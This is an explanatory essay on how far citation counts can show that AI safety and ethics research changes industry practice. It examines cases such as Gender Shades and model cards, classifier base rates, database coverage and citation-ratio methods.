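# Citation counts as evidence of whether AI safety and ethics research shapes practice

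## What citation counts are meant to show

A citation count is the number of documents in a given database that list a given work in their references. Citation counts are the basic data of bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and the references between them, and universities, funders and scholars use them to judge how much research has mattered. Much research on preventing harm from AI systems and on their moral and social effects (safety and ethics research) aims to change what companies and engineers do. Because few outsiders can watch engineers at work, people who want to know whether the research has had that effect often look at how many papers cite it, who wrote those papers and how soon they appeared.

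One of the best-known cases is Gender Shades, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph of the face, and found that the programs did worst on darker-skinned women. Five years later, in *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the Algorithmic Justice League said in a single sentence that the paper had been cited more than 3,400 times and that it "has shaped industry practice, policy agendas, and academic research". Buolamwini founded the League, so it was describing its own founder's influence.

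According to the League, the major firms that the project evaluated all committed, to varying degrees, to stop selling facial recognition to police. IBM left the business altogether, and Microsoft announced that it would retire its gender classifier. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, in *Dr Joy Buolamwini*, gives the research sole credit for the halt in police sales, saying it "compelled three tech giants" to act. The League is more careful, and places the commitments after the murder of George Floyd and amid growing opposition to biometric surveillance. Gender Shades also tested gender classification, while police mostly want software that identifies people, so Microsoft's decision about its classifier is more closely related to the paper's findings than the police commitments are. The paper may well have influenced all of these decisions, but its 3,400 citations are very little help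 in determining how much.

### Citations and the databases that hold them

A citation is an entry in one document's reference list that names an earlier work. Discussing Gender Shades for ten pages adds one to its count, and so does mentioning it once in a list of six works. A citation database gathers the reference lists of the documents it covers and matches each entry to the work it names. Google Scholar is probably the most familiar one. No database covers everything, so a count means little without the name of the database and the date.

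A second much-cited paper shows the difference this makes. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) observed that developers had no standard way to document how well a trained model performs, and proposed that they publish a short document, a "model card", with each release. The database Scinapse lists 983 citations for the paper, while Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, put the figure above 2,000. Scinapse gives no date for its count and Peng and colleagues name no database for theirs, so the counts could differ because they were made at different times, because they cover different sources, or both.

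### The steps between a paper and a product

People who look at citation counts usually want to know about uptake, the use of a research result in building, testing, releasing or running an AI system. The people responsible for uptake are practitioners, meaning anyone who builds or runs AI systems, whether or not they publish papers. Uptake is hard to observe, so people often use citation counts as a proxy, meaning something they can measure in its place.

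Several steps separate a paper's publication from its use in practice. Someone notices the paper, reads it, cites it, and uses it in a method of their own, and then a team adopts that method in a product or procedure. A citation records only the third of these steps. It makes the first two likely, though authors do cite papers they have not read, and it doesn't show whether the last two happened.

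Researchers have tried to measure how much research is lost at each step on the way to professional practice. For *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (2001), Landry, Amara and Lamari sent a questionnaire to 3,252 social scientists at Canadian universities in January 1998 and received 1,229 usable replies. They asked which of six successive stages each scholar's research had reached over the previous five years, and counted a stage as reached if the scholar answered that it happened at least "sometimes".

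| Stage | What the scholar reported | Scholars who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission | I sent my results to the practitioners concerned | 868 |
| Cognition | They read and understood my reports | 800 |
| Reference | They cited my work in their own reports and strategies | 630 |
| Effort | They made efforts to adopt my results | 534 |
| Influence | My results influenced their decisions | 460 |
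| Application | My results gave rise to applications | 412 |

About a third of the scholars whose work practitioners had cited did not go on to report any application of it. That proportion does not carry over to AI, because the respondents were social scientists rating their own influence by a lenient standard nearly three decades ago. A "reference" here also meant a citation in a practitioner's own report, which is much closer to practice than a citation in a conference paper. The proportion would probably be larger for scholarly citations, though the survey has no data on that.

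The ladder also misses research that practitioners apply without ever citing it, which is common enough in AI to matter. Landry and colleagues treated each stage as depending on the one before, so a scholar whose results practitioners used this way would drop out at "reference".

### Cited without use, used without citation

A paper may cite the proposal for model cards with or without using it. Peng and colleagues looked for good examples of model cards and datasheets, a similar document for datasets, by searching Google Scholar for papers that cite the original proposals. They assumed that authors who cite the proposals are more likely to follow them. The search turned up cards for Llama 2, InstructGPT and the image-segmentation model SAM, all from large AI developers. In those cases, the team citing the proposal had released a model and written a card for it. But Peng and colleagues also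 cite the model card proposal in their own study of documentation, for which they released no model. Each of these papers adds one to the citation count, which doesn't distinguish between the many reasons authors cite.

Use without citation is easiest to see on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing AI models. In its documentation page *Model Cards*, Hugging Face tells developers to describe intended uses and limitations as Mitchell and colleagues set out. A developer who fills in the template uses their idea without having to cite their paper. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the platform in January 2026 and found that 498 had a card.

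That near-universal rate partly reflects how the platform works, because Hugging Face displays the README file of any model's repository as its card. A better measure of what the original authors wanted is the number of models whose cards had safety-specific fields, which was 376, or about 75%. Even there, Chae and colleagues found that safety sections frequently consist of general warnings, with no account of how anyone tested the model or where it failed. A citation count could not have shown how widely the format spread, or that careful reporting spread less.

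The idea also appears outside scholarly reference lists. The chipmaker NVIDIA credits the 2019 conference version of the paper in a developer blog post, *Enhancing AI Transparency and Ethical Considerations with Model Card++*, which presents the company's own extended card. The law firm ZwillGen, summarising California's new rules for developers of the most advanced models, advises that publishing a system card or model card can satisfy a duty to report on risk. Researchers can also spread an idea through their later work. Margaret Mitchell, lead author of the original proposal, co-wrote Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook*, which came with an updated template.

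Even in research papers, authors often name an idea without citing its source. In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) tried to count how often this happens in physics. They used a topic model, a statistical method that groups words and documents by theme, to find phrases, such as "quantum discord", so closely tied to a founding paper that an expert would recognise the reference at once. They then searched the full text of physics papers for uses of these phrases without a citation to any of the founding papers. On average, they found 0.98 of these hidden citations for every ordinary one. For the 1981 paper that introduced cosmological inflation, the ratio was 8.8 to 1. They call the figures for single papers provisional, because their method counts hidden citations by topic and then has to divide them among the topic's founding papers.

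Across topics, the more often physicists mentioned an idea, the less likely they were to cite its source (a rank correlation of about −0.61). Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in computer science. They did not test the phrase "model card", but it seems likely to follow the same pattern. If it does, the paper's citation count will increasingly understate its reach as model cards become routine.

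### Three claims resting on one number

People use citation counts to support three different claims about a piece of safety or ethics research. The most modest is that the research community noticed it. A citation count is close to direct evidence of this, provided one compares it with the counts of papers of similar age in the same field. The comparison matters because typical counts are low and the top ones are very high. Among the physics papers that Meng and colleagues studied, the average paper had 1.4 citations and the average founding paper had 434.

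A stronger claim is that technical researchers built on the work, meaning that people who design models, training methods or tests used something from it. A citation total cannot support this claim, because it counts machine learning papers together with papers in law, sociology and policy. An analyst has to pick out the technical papers and read the passages that cite the work. For example, a paper that tested a new classifier on Buolamwini and Gebru's set of faces would count as building on Gender Shades, but a paper that only listed Gender Shades in its introduction as another example of bias would not.

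The most important claim is that practitioners changed what they do, and citations are the least direct evidence for it. Supporting it requires a record from practice, such as a product announcement, a written procedure, code in a running system or a first-hand account from an engineer. It also requires a date and some reason to think the change would not have happened anyway. Microsoft's announcement about its gender classifier is such a record. Showing that Gender Shades led to the change would take more evidence, since other pressures on the company were growing over the same years.

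The League makes all three claims in its sentence about Gender Shades. The 3,400 citations are good evidence for the part about academic research but poor evidence for the part about industry.

### Who counts citations, and why

Scholars who study the AI industry rely heavily on citation counts. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024, revised January 2026), Ahmed, Das and colleagues analysed more than 6 million articles and 32 million patent citations to study industry's engagement with "responsible AI" research, their label for systematic work on AI's ethical, social and legal sides. They found that leading AI firms publish far less of it than of conventional AI research and that company patents seldom cite it, and they infer that the research is only weakly linked to commercial products. Inferring little uptake from few citations risks the opposite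 error from the one in the Gender Shades case, because a practice like the model card can spread through thousands of releases without anyone having a reason to cite it in a patent.

Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, give some support for using citation counts as a proxy. Among 1,747 responsible AI papers, they found that the small group that had reached patents or code repositories was highly cited. This support is limited because the finding doesn't show how many highly cited papers never reached either.

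Fellowship programmes report citations as results. MATS, which trains researchers in AI safety, told applicants for its summer 2026 programme that its fellows had co-authored more than 150 papers with over 7,400 citations and an h-index of 37, meaning that 37 of the papers have at least 37 citations each. In another announcement for the same programme, MATS puts the citation count at over 7,800 and links to a Google Scholar profile, where readers can check the source and the number. MATS doesn't say in either announcement that developers use the papers, so readers who take the figures as a sign of safer AI systems are drawing that inference themselves.

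Authors also use citation counts to show that a topic deserves attention. In November 2025 Peng and colleagues wrote that the popularity of model cards and datasheets "is evidenced by high citation counts", and also cited the adoption of model cards on Hugging Face. If popularity means popularity among developers, that adoption is the stronger evidence. They also noted that earlier studies had found the documents inconsistent and often incomplete.

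There are still good reasons to count citations. Anyone can look them up and repeat a published count. Meng and colleagues point out that citation data are now free for research, while publishers restrict access to the full texts that a closer reading would require. Citation records also cover decades. Septiandri and colleagues drew their sample from 200,000 papers published between 1980 and 2022, and nobody has comparable records of what engineers did over that period.

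The alternatives to citation counts take a lot of work or give incomplete coverage. Landry and colleagues wrote to more than 3,000 people to get 1,229 usable answers, and those answers were scholars' opinions of their own influence. Chae and colleagues could look at practice directly only because Hugging Face's model cards are public. Outsiders see far less of the work inside a company that sells access to a closed model, although California now requires the largest developers of advanced models to disclose information including summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, as ZwillGen explains. For a question about thousands of papers and dozens of firms, citations are often the only evidence that exists for all of them.

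## Selecting the papers and the citation records

To count citations across thousands of papers, researchers must first decide which papers to include and where to look up the citations. They don't agree on what counts as safety and ethics research, and different ways of selecting the papers produce very different collections.

### Conferences and lists of organisations

The simplest rule is to take every paper from the conferences devoted to the subject. Anyone can repeat this selection without having to judge individual papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) takes the ethics half of its collection this way, with 1,775 papers from FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, and AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

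However, the rule misses most ethics research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. About 66% of the ethics papers had appeared at general conferences on machine learning and language processing. People who build models also publish at those conferences, so the rule drops the ethics papers they are most likely to see. It also includes some papers from outside both fields. Silva's figures imply that about 12% of the papers at the study's three ethics conferences met the definition of neither ethics nor safety research.

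The conference rule hardly works for safety research, because the field has no peer-reviewed conference entirely its own. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore built the safety half of their collection from an earlier set of peer-reviewed safety papers and added work by 35 labs and individual researchers, among them OpenAI, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute. They went to the labs' websites because new safety research often comes out as preprints (papers posted before peer review) and blog posts. This gave them 1,780 safety papers, bringing the whole collection to 3,555.

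A list of organisations brings in that work but leaves out the many researchers its compilers haven't heard of. A public tracker of safety research covers every paper accepted at the machine learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026. Its makers used a language model to pick out 2,328 safety papers from 55,794, then searched the full texts for links to known safety organisations and funders. They found such links in only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that they could retrieve. The search could miss some links, but a collection based on a list like theirs would probably leave out most of that year's safety papers at these conferences.

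A list also favours organisations that are already prominent, so it is a poor starting point for asking whether prominent organisations take notice of safety research. Because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose their ethics papers by conference and their safety papers largely by organisation, any difference in citations between the two groups could come from the selection rules.

### Keywords

A keyword search looks for chosen terms in titles and abstracts, and can cover far more journals and conferences than anyone could check by hand. For one of their datasets, Ahmed and colleagues consulted eight experts and compiled over 170 terms, including "algorithmic bias", "hate speech" and "model card". They searched the Scopus database for these terms and found 36,022 papers from 2010 to 2022.

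A keyword search can return irrelevant papers because the same word can mean different things. Ahmed and colleagues point out that a search for "fairness" would return "Achieving proportional fairness in WiFi networks via bandit convex optimization", a paper about sharing network capacity. Requiring papers to mention machine learning as well might not exclude it, since bandit algorithms are a machine learning method. The experts' list avoids this problem by using longer phrases such as "fairness metric", but it also contains the broader terms "transparent", "compliance" and "climate change". Ahmed and colleagues conclude that keywords alone tend to overstate how much responsible AI research there is.

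A keyword search can also miss relevant work. The experts' list includes "AI safety" and "value alignment", but not "reward hacking" (a system earning its reward in ways its designers didn't intend) or "scalable oversight" (supervising systems whose work people can't easily check). The search would find papers on those topics only if they used another listed term. Findings about "responsible AI" based on this list are therefore weak evidence about technical safety research.

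Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, wrote lists of 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and tested them on 225 papers whose subject they already knew. The safety list caught 91% of the safety papers, with a false-positive rate of 41%. Some of those false positives may come from the terms "testing" and "validation", which are everyday words in machine learning. The ethics list did worse, catching 80% of the ethics papers with a false-positive rate of 56%.

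Those false-positive rates can't hold for ordinary papers, because when Roytburg and Miller ran both lists on 102,329 conference papers, only 12% matched any term. The rates may be high because the test counted ethics papers containing a safety term, and safety papers containing an ethics term, as errors.

### A trained classifier

A classifier learns from labelled examples instead of relying on a fixed list of words. Ahmed and colleagues trained theirs on 7,355 papers, of which 930 were examples of responsible AI research. Most of the 930 came from FAccT, AIES and a third ethics conference, EAAMO.

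They combined two programs. SciBERT, a language model trained on more than a million research articles, scored each paper's abstract. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, scored the title together with the name of the journal or conference. Ahmed and colleagues then took a weighted sum:

final score = 0.7 × SciBERT score + 0.3 × XGBoost score

A paper with a final score above 0.5 counted as responsible AI research. If both scores run from 0 to 1, a paper whose abstract scores above about 0.71 always qualifies, and one whose abstract scores below about 0.29 never does. Between those values, the result also depends on the title and venue. For example, a paper whose abstract scores 0.6 is excluded if its title and venue score is 0.2, for a total of 0.48, but included if that score is 0.4, for a total of 0.54. A paper with the same abstract might therefore qualify at FAccT but not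 in an engineering journal.

This method can find relevant papers in any outlet, including those that use none of the expected keywords. But it selects papers that resemble its examples, which here came mainly from ethics conferences. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss some topics that companies work on.

To check their results, they retrained the classifier on different sets of papers, then repeated the analysis with expert keywords and with a language model. They compared four language models and chose Gemini 1.5 Flash, which they gave a few dozen labelled examples. With all three methods, they found that responsible AI research made up a smaller share of leading firms' publications than of leading universities'.

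That agreement is good evidence for the comparison between firms and universities. It is weaker evidence that the classifier selected the right papers, because three methods can produce the same gap from different sets of papers. The language model was also not a fully independent check, because Ahmed and colleagues had judged it partly by how well it matched their classifier.

### The base-rate problem

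Ahmed and colleagues also checked 500 randomly selected papers by hand and found that the classifier had labelled 92.4% of them correctly. This figure is the classifier's accuracy. Anyone counting citations needs to know its precision, the share of flagged papers that are relevant, which can be far lower than accuracy when relevant papers are rare.

An invented example shows how far apart they can be. Suppose 200 of 10,000 AI papers are safety papers, which makes the base rate, the share of a class in the whole population, 2%. Suppose also that a classifier has 90% sensitivity, meaning it flags 90% of the safety papers, and 93% specificity, meaning it correctly leaves 93% of the other papers unflagged.

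- It flags 180 of the 200 safety papers.
- It also flags 7% of the 9,800 other papers, which is 686.
- Of the 866 papers it flags, only 180 are safety papers, or about 21%.

This classifier is still 93% accurate. If every paper in the example had ten citations, an analyst would credit safety research with 8,660 citations, but only 1,800 of those would belong to safety papers.

False positives also hide differences between groups. If safety papers made up 1% of one group's output and 3% of another's, the same classifier would flag about 7.8% of the first group's papers and 9.5% of the second's, so a threefold difference would look small. This counts somewhat in favour of Ahmed and colleagues' comparison, because random errors would make a gap between firms and universities harder to find. Errors that fell more heavily on one group could still create a false gap.

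Their classifier must have had a specificity well above 93%, because out of nearly 6 million papers it labelled only 10,799, less than 0.2%, as responsible AI research by authors solely from universities or solely from firms. But when relevant papers are this rare, even a tiny error rate matters, and wrongly flagging one irrelevant paper in a thousand would add about 5,900 to the collection. The best check is to draw a random sample from only the flagged papers and report how many are relevant, then do the same with the rejected papers to estimate how many relevant ones the classifier missed.

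A second filter also helps. If the 866 flagged papers in the example went through another classifier with the same error rates, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, about 210 would remain and 77% of them would be safety papers. Together, the two classifiers would miss 38 of the original 200 safety papers. In practice, two classifiers often make the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

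### Language models and the definition they apply

Roytburg and Miller used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as their second filter. They gave it the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 papers that had matched a keyword and asked whether each paper's main topic was AI safety or AI ethics. The model kept 6,442 papers. On a sample of 120 decisions, two human annotators agreed with the model 91% and 94% of the time. The sample contained only papers that had matched a keyword, so it doesn't measure how many relevant papers the keywords missed.

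Silva avoided that problem by having a language model screen every abstract. Silva told it to keep a paper when in doubt, and 8,374 papers got through. A second round with longer instructions removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Silva then repeated both rounds on samples with a model from a different developer. The two models agreed on 98% of the screening decisions but on only 85% of the judgements about side issues. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was a modest 0.46 for the side-issue judgements.

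A language model can distinguish statistical bias from social bias, but its labels still depend on the definition of the field it is given. Silva defines safety as the alignment, misuse and control of highly capable systems, and puts general reliability work in a separate class. Roytburg and Miller use a broader definition that includes robustness and explainability. Silva matched 4,317 papers that appeared in both collections and compared their labels. The table gives the results for the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as ethics or safety.

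| Label in Roytburg and Miller | Papers | Silva: ethics | Silva: safety | Silva: reliability | Silva: general machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |

The two studies largely agree on which papers count as ethics research, but Silva classifies as safety research only about a quarter of the papers that Roytburg and Miller did. Some of the disagreement must come from classification errors, but Silva attributes most of it to the definitions, and either definition is defensible. A claim that companies cite, or ignore, "safety research" could depend on whether the collection includes papers about robust image recognition. An analyst can guard against this by reporting the result under both a narrow and a broad definition.

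### What the databases cover

Scopus and Web of Science index journals and conferences that have passed a selection process, so their main citation counts come mostly from peer-reviewed work. Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex combine publishers' records with those of preprint servers such as arXiv, where AI researchers post much of their work. Google Scholar has the broadest coverage, including preprints, theses and reports from across the web, but it also has more duplicates and errors. None of the five systematically covers forum posts, company blog posts or system cards (reports in which developers describe a model's tests and risks), although some are indexed when someone also posts them as a preprint or a PDF.

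Even peer-reviewed conference papers can take more than one source to collect. Ahmed and colleagues gathered 851 papers from the three ethics conferences. They could not get them all from Scopus, so they took 103 (12%) from the conferences' own websites. Roytburg and Miller started with the computer science index DBLP, which lists papers without their abstracts. They added abstracts from Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex and OpenReview, a site that hosts conference submissions, and found them for 97.7% of all the papers and 94.8% of those from NeurIPS. A search of abstracts can't find the papers whose abstracts are missing.

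### Why databases undercount safety research

Safety researchers publish an unusual amount of work outside journals and conferences. They post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two online discussion sites, and AI companies publish research on their own websites. A citation database can't count citations to a forum post that has no record of its own. If the database doesn't index a company report, it also misses every reference in that report, including references to ordinary conference papers.

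Careless referencing makes the first problem worse. Roytburg and Miller cite a 2022 post on types of misalignment but list its author as "Alignment Forum", so software that matches citations to people could not credit whoever wrote it.

The paper by Ahmed and colleagues shows how much a collection of peer-reviewed papers can miss. As examples of serious corporate work, they name Anthropic's "Constitutional AI", a method for training models on written principles, and its 2024 research on interpreting what happens inside a neural network. Anthropic released the first as a preprint and the second on its own website. Neither would appear in their main dataset, which contains only peer-reviewed papers published up to 2022.

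This kind of gap can change a study's conclusions. Silva found only 28 papers, or 1.3% of the safety papers, on four topics related to catastrophic risk: controlling AI systems that may be untrustworthy, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk. Silva concludes that the field rarely studies the dangers it warns about. But the study leaves out preprints, workshop papers and industry reports, where much of this work appears. The finding is sound for the main programmes of these ten conferences, but it doesn't show how much such research exists.

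The documents missing from the database are especially important for measuring uptake, because they include system cards and labs' technical reports, which practitioners write themselves. An analyst who needs the references in these documents has to collect the documents by hand. It makes sense to report these references separately from the database count, because hand collection favours the companies whose documents are easiest to find.

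### Preprints and duplicate records

Many AI papers, including the model card proposal, have both a preprint and a published version. Some databases merge the two into one record, but this sometimes fails, leaving the citations split between two records.

Suppose a database shows 60 citations for the preprint of a safety paper and 50 for the published version, and 10 documents appear in both lists. Someone who looks up only the published version will report 50 citations, and someone who adds the two figures will report 110. The correct number of citing documents is 100. If 15 of those are preprints whose published versions are also among the 100, 85 distinct papers cite the work.

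Roytburg and Miller excluded arXiv partly to avoid double counting, though they accept that they may miss the most recent research as a result. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh kept preprints and removed the duplicates. Removing duplicates takes care because authors often change a paper's title before publication, which is why the makers of the conference tracker failed to retrieve 45 of the 999 safety papers from 2026.

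Matching papers by DOI, the permanent code that publishers assign to a paper, works even when a title changes, but a preprint and its published version usually have different DOIs. Ahmed and colleagues used DOIs to link papers to the patents that cite them, so their method could have missed a citation if the patent's reference led to the preprint's DOI. An analyst can miss fewer citations by collecting all of a paper's DOIs and titles before looking up its citations, and then counting each citing work once.

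## Measuring whether technical papers cite safety and ethics work

Even an accurate citation total doesn't show who cited a paper, so an analyst has to split it by the community that the citing papers come from. Suppose a paper on fairness has 1,000 citations: 560 from law, policy and social science, 400 from other safety and ethics papers, and 40 from technical papers, meaning papers on designing, training or testing models, excluding safety and ethics research. A second paper has 150 citations, 90 of them from technical papers. The first is far better known, but the second has probably had more effect on the people who design models.

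### A table of who cites whom

A table can show the split for a whole field. The analyst assigns each paper in the collection to one community, then counts the references between these papers. Each reference adds one to the cell in the citing community's row and the cited community's column. The figures below are invented.

| Citing papers | References to technical papers | To safety papers | To ethics papers | All references |
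|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 99,500 | 400 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Safety | 1,650 | 300 | 50 | 2,000 |
| Ethics | 1,650 | 50 | 300 | 2,000 |
| All | 102,800 | 750 | 450 | 104,000 |

The top row shows that technical papers made 400 references to safety papers and only 100 to ethics papers. A single column for both fields would have hidden this difference. The 1,650 references from safety papers to technical papers are evidence of what safety researchers read, not of who reads their work.

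It is hard to decide which papers belong in the top row because much safety and ethics research is itself technical. Silva found that 97% of safety papers appeared at conferences on machine learning and language processing, and that 94% of them and 69% of ethics papers relied on automated metrics. Even at FAccT, an ethics conference, *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) identified two clusters of machine learning papers that cite one another, one on fairness and one on explaining models' decisions. An analyst who treated every paper at a machine learning conference as technical would count safety researchers citing their colleagues as evidence of outside interest. Merging the three rows of the invented table has the same effect, raising the references to safety and ethics work from 500 to 1,200.

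*MAIR* (2021) tabulates citations among papers on explainable AI, which studies how to make a model's decisions understandable. It sorts the papers by whether their authors worked in universities, in companies or in both. Papers from universities alone made 38% of their references to papers by mixed teams and 17% to other purely academic papers. Mixed teams divided their references almost identically, at 39% and 17%, so the table gives no sign that the two groups differ in their preference for work with industry partners. About 40% of the references in both groups went to papers with no identified affiliation, which is enough to overturn any pattern in the rest.

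### Observed and expected references

In the invented table, technical papers made 500 of their 100,000 references to safety and ethics work. Whether that is few depends on how much of this work there was to cite. If safety and ethics papers are 2% of what authors could have cited, then authors who picked their references at random would have cited them about 2,000 times:

expected references = 100,000 × 0.02 = 2,000

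observed-to-expected ratio = 500 ÷ 2,000 = 0.25

Technical papers therefore cite safety and ethics work a quarter as often as its size alone would suggest. If each field makes up half of the 2%, the expected number of references is 1,000 for each, and the ratios are 0.4 for safety and 0.1 for ethics. The ratio can also show interest that looks trivial in a raw count. Only 50 of the 2,000 references in safety papers were to ethics papers, but the number expected by chance was 20, so the ratio is 2.5.

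Nobody picks references at random, and someone who writes about faster training on a new chip has no reason to cite a paper on hiring discrimination. Most specialisms get a large part of their citations from their own members, so outsiders usually cite them at a ratio below 1. A ratio of 0.25 therefore doesn't mean that technical authors left out three-quarters of the references they should have made. A fairer test is to compare it with the same ratio for other specialisms of about the same size. For example, 0.25 for safety and ethics is ordinary if technical papers cite work on recommender systems at a ratio of 0.3, but low if they cite it at 0.8.

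Labelling errors tend to push the ratio towards 1. In the invented example from the discussion of base rates, only 21% of the papers the classifier flagged were really safety papers. Technical authors would cite the other 79% at a ratio of about 1, like any other technical work, so a true ratio of 0.25 would come out at roughly 0.85. The analyst would wrongly conclude that technical researchers cite safety papers almost as often as expected.

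### Deciding what authors could have cited

The expected number depends on the 2% share, and there is more than one defensible way to calculate that share. The example used safety and ethics papers' share of all papers. An analyst can instead use their share of all citations received, which in the table is 1,200 out of 104,000, or 1.15%. The expected number then falls to about 1,154 and the ratio rises to 0.43.

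This second version compares technical papers with all citing papers, including the technical papers themselves. Because technical papers make 96% of the references in the table, the number of citations expected from them falls when they rarely cite a field. If they made every reference, the ratio would be 1 however rarely they cited safety or ethics. The share of papers is therefore better for judging whether technical researchers overlook a field, while the share of citations is useful for comparing how several communities cite.

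Dates matter even more, at least for safety. Silva found that safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. But papers written in 2025 mostly cited earlier work, and the safety share for 2020 to 2024 was only 1.8% by Silva's counts. Suppose technical papers from 2025 made 100,000 references to papers from these conferences, 1,500 of them to safety papers. With the 2025 share, the expected number is about 6,360 and the ratio is 0.24, which looks like neglect. With the earlier share, the expected number is about 1,830 and the ratio is 0.82. The right ratio is probably between the two, because researchers favour recent papers and also cite preprints from the same year. It would be more accurate to calculate the expected number separately for each year of cited papers and add up the results.

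The choice of period makes almost no difference for ethics, whose share was 6.1% for 2020 to 2024 and 6.0% in 2025. The choice of conferences matters more. About a third of ethics papers appeared at the three ethics conferences in Silva's collection, so counting only machine learning and language conferences lowers the ethics share from 6.1% to 4.1%. If technical papers seldom cite the excluded papers, the number of observed references hardly changes and the ratio of observed to expected references rises by nearly half. The safety figures barely change because few safety papers appear at ethics conferences.

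### Field normalisation

Field normalisation applies the same idea to a single paper. Citation habits differ between fields, and older papers have had longer to collect citations, so analysts divide a paper's citation count by the average for papers of the same field, year and type:

normalised score = citations received ÷ average citations of the comparison papers

The score depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose a safety paper from 2023 has 30 citations. If machine learning papers from that year average 20, its score is 1.5, or 50% above average. If safety papers average 40, its score is 0.75. If the analyst classes it as social science, where the average might be 10, its score is 3. All three scores are correct, and someone promoting the paper could choose the last one. For a question about technical uptake, other technical papers are usually the right comparison, because technical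 authors choose between them and safety papers when deciding what to cite.

Normalising the total doesn't replace the split by community, because a paper can score 3 without a single technical citation. But the analyst can normalise the technical citations alone, which gives the observed-to-expected ratio in another form. If the invented collection holds 10,000 papers, the 100,000 technical references give each paper an average of 10 citations. The 200 safety and ethics papers receive 500 of them, or 2.5 each on average, and 2.5 divided by 10 is again 0.25.

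The ratio is an average, so one famous paper can distort it. If a single paper received 300 of the 500 references, the other 199 papers received about one each, and their ratio is only 0.1. It helps to also report the median and the share of papers that no technical paper has cited.

Reference lists also vary in length. A law article may cite several times as many works as a short conference paper, so citations from law journals are easier to get. Some analysts adjust for this by dividing each citation by the length of the list it comes from, so that one of 20 references counts as 0.05 and one of 200 counts as 0.005. The ratio corrects similarly for a whole community, because the expected number rises with the number of references the community makes.

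### What AI papers have cited since 1950

No published study appears to have measured how often technical machine learning papers cite safety or ethics papers. Large sets of citation data are available. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), a study of how funding from large technology companies relates to citation habits, draws on 3.3 million references from 114,090 AI papers. But researchers would still have to label both the citing and the cited papers, which is difficult. For now, the available evidence comes from studies of related questions.

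*The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers the longest period. It uses the Microsoft Academic Graph, a large database of papers and their references, to follow citations between AI and other fields from 1950 onwards. Early AI researchers cited philosophy, geography and art strongly, while modern ones cite mathematics and computer science most. A summary on co-author Iyad Rahwan's website, *evolution of AI*, also mentions a declining reliance on psychology and cognitive science.

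This history is consistent with the idea that technical researchers have turned inwards, but it is weak evidence about ethics in particular. Philosophy also includes logic and the philosophy of mind, which early AI researchers had technical reasons to read. The study groups papers by whole academic field, so a fairness paper from a computer science conference would probably count as computer science, and a modern AI paper that cited it would appear to cite its own field. The study also appeared before most of the growth in safety research that Silva recorded.

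Frank and colleagues also looked at citations in the opposite direction. They found that other fields, including the social sciences, had not increased their references to AI research in proportion to its growing output, which is in effect an observed-to-expected comparison. In a blog post about the study, *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank added that companies were overtaking universities as the hubs of AI research, and that social scientists were less likely to cite papers from industry. He worried that the social effects of new systems might therefore go unnoticed until after their release. If he is right, the distance between technical and social research comes partly from the social side, so a low count of citations in technical papers can't be blamed on engineers alone.

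Later work has only partly addressed this question. Digital Science's *Fragmentation of AI research* maps a decade of citations between six fields in which AI research takes place, including computational biology and psychology, but neither safety nor ethics is among them.

An older way to measure technical researchers' interest is to look for words in titles. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (2018), in *On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, searched 110,108 papers for terms such as "accountability", "moral" and "privacy". At the main AI and robotics conferences, they never found more than about 12 matches per 1,000 papers in any five-year period, compared with up to 80 in computing journals. Classical AI terms such as "planning" and fashionable ones such as "deep learning" were far more common. These comparisons show how little work on ethics the conferences published,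 but a researcher can cite ethics papers without using such terms in a title.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller chose to study co-authorship instead of citation. They argue that writing a paper together is direct evidence of engagement, while citations are a noisy sign of how researchers received a work. That is reasonable for studying collaboration, but it can't show whether technical papers draw on safety and ethics work, because engineers can build on a safety paper without ever meeting its authors. Their sample of 6,442 papers from twelve conferences excludes preprints and covers only safety and ethics, so it lacks the technical papers whose citations would need to be checked.

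They linked any two authors who had written a paper together, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection. They labelled each author as safety, ethics or mixed based on the keywords in that author's papers. The share of links that join two people with the same label, called homophily, was 83.1%, which is the source of their statement that over 80% of collaborations stay within one field.

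That figure seems to leave out mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network and are the people most likely to connect the fields. Roytburg and Miller also report homophily of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, and the three percentages fit together exactly if the calculation ignores every link to a mixed author. The remaining authors are still separated by field. The percentages imply that about 49% of their links would have crossed between safety and ethics if they had chosen partners without regard to field, but only 16.9% did, a ratio of about 0.34.

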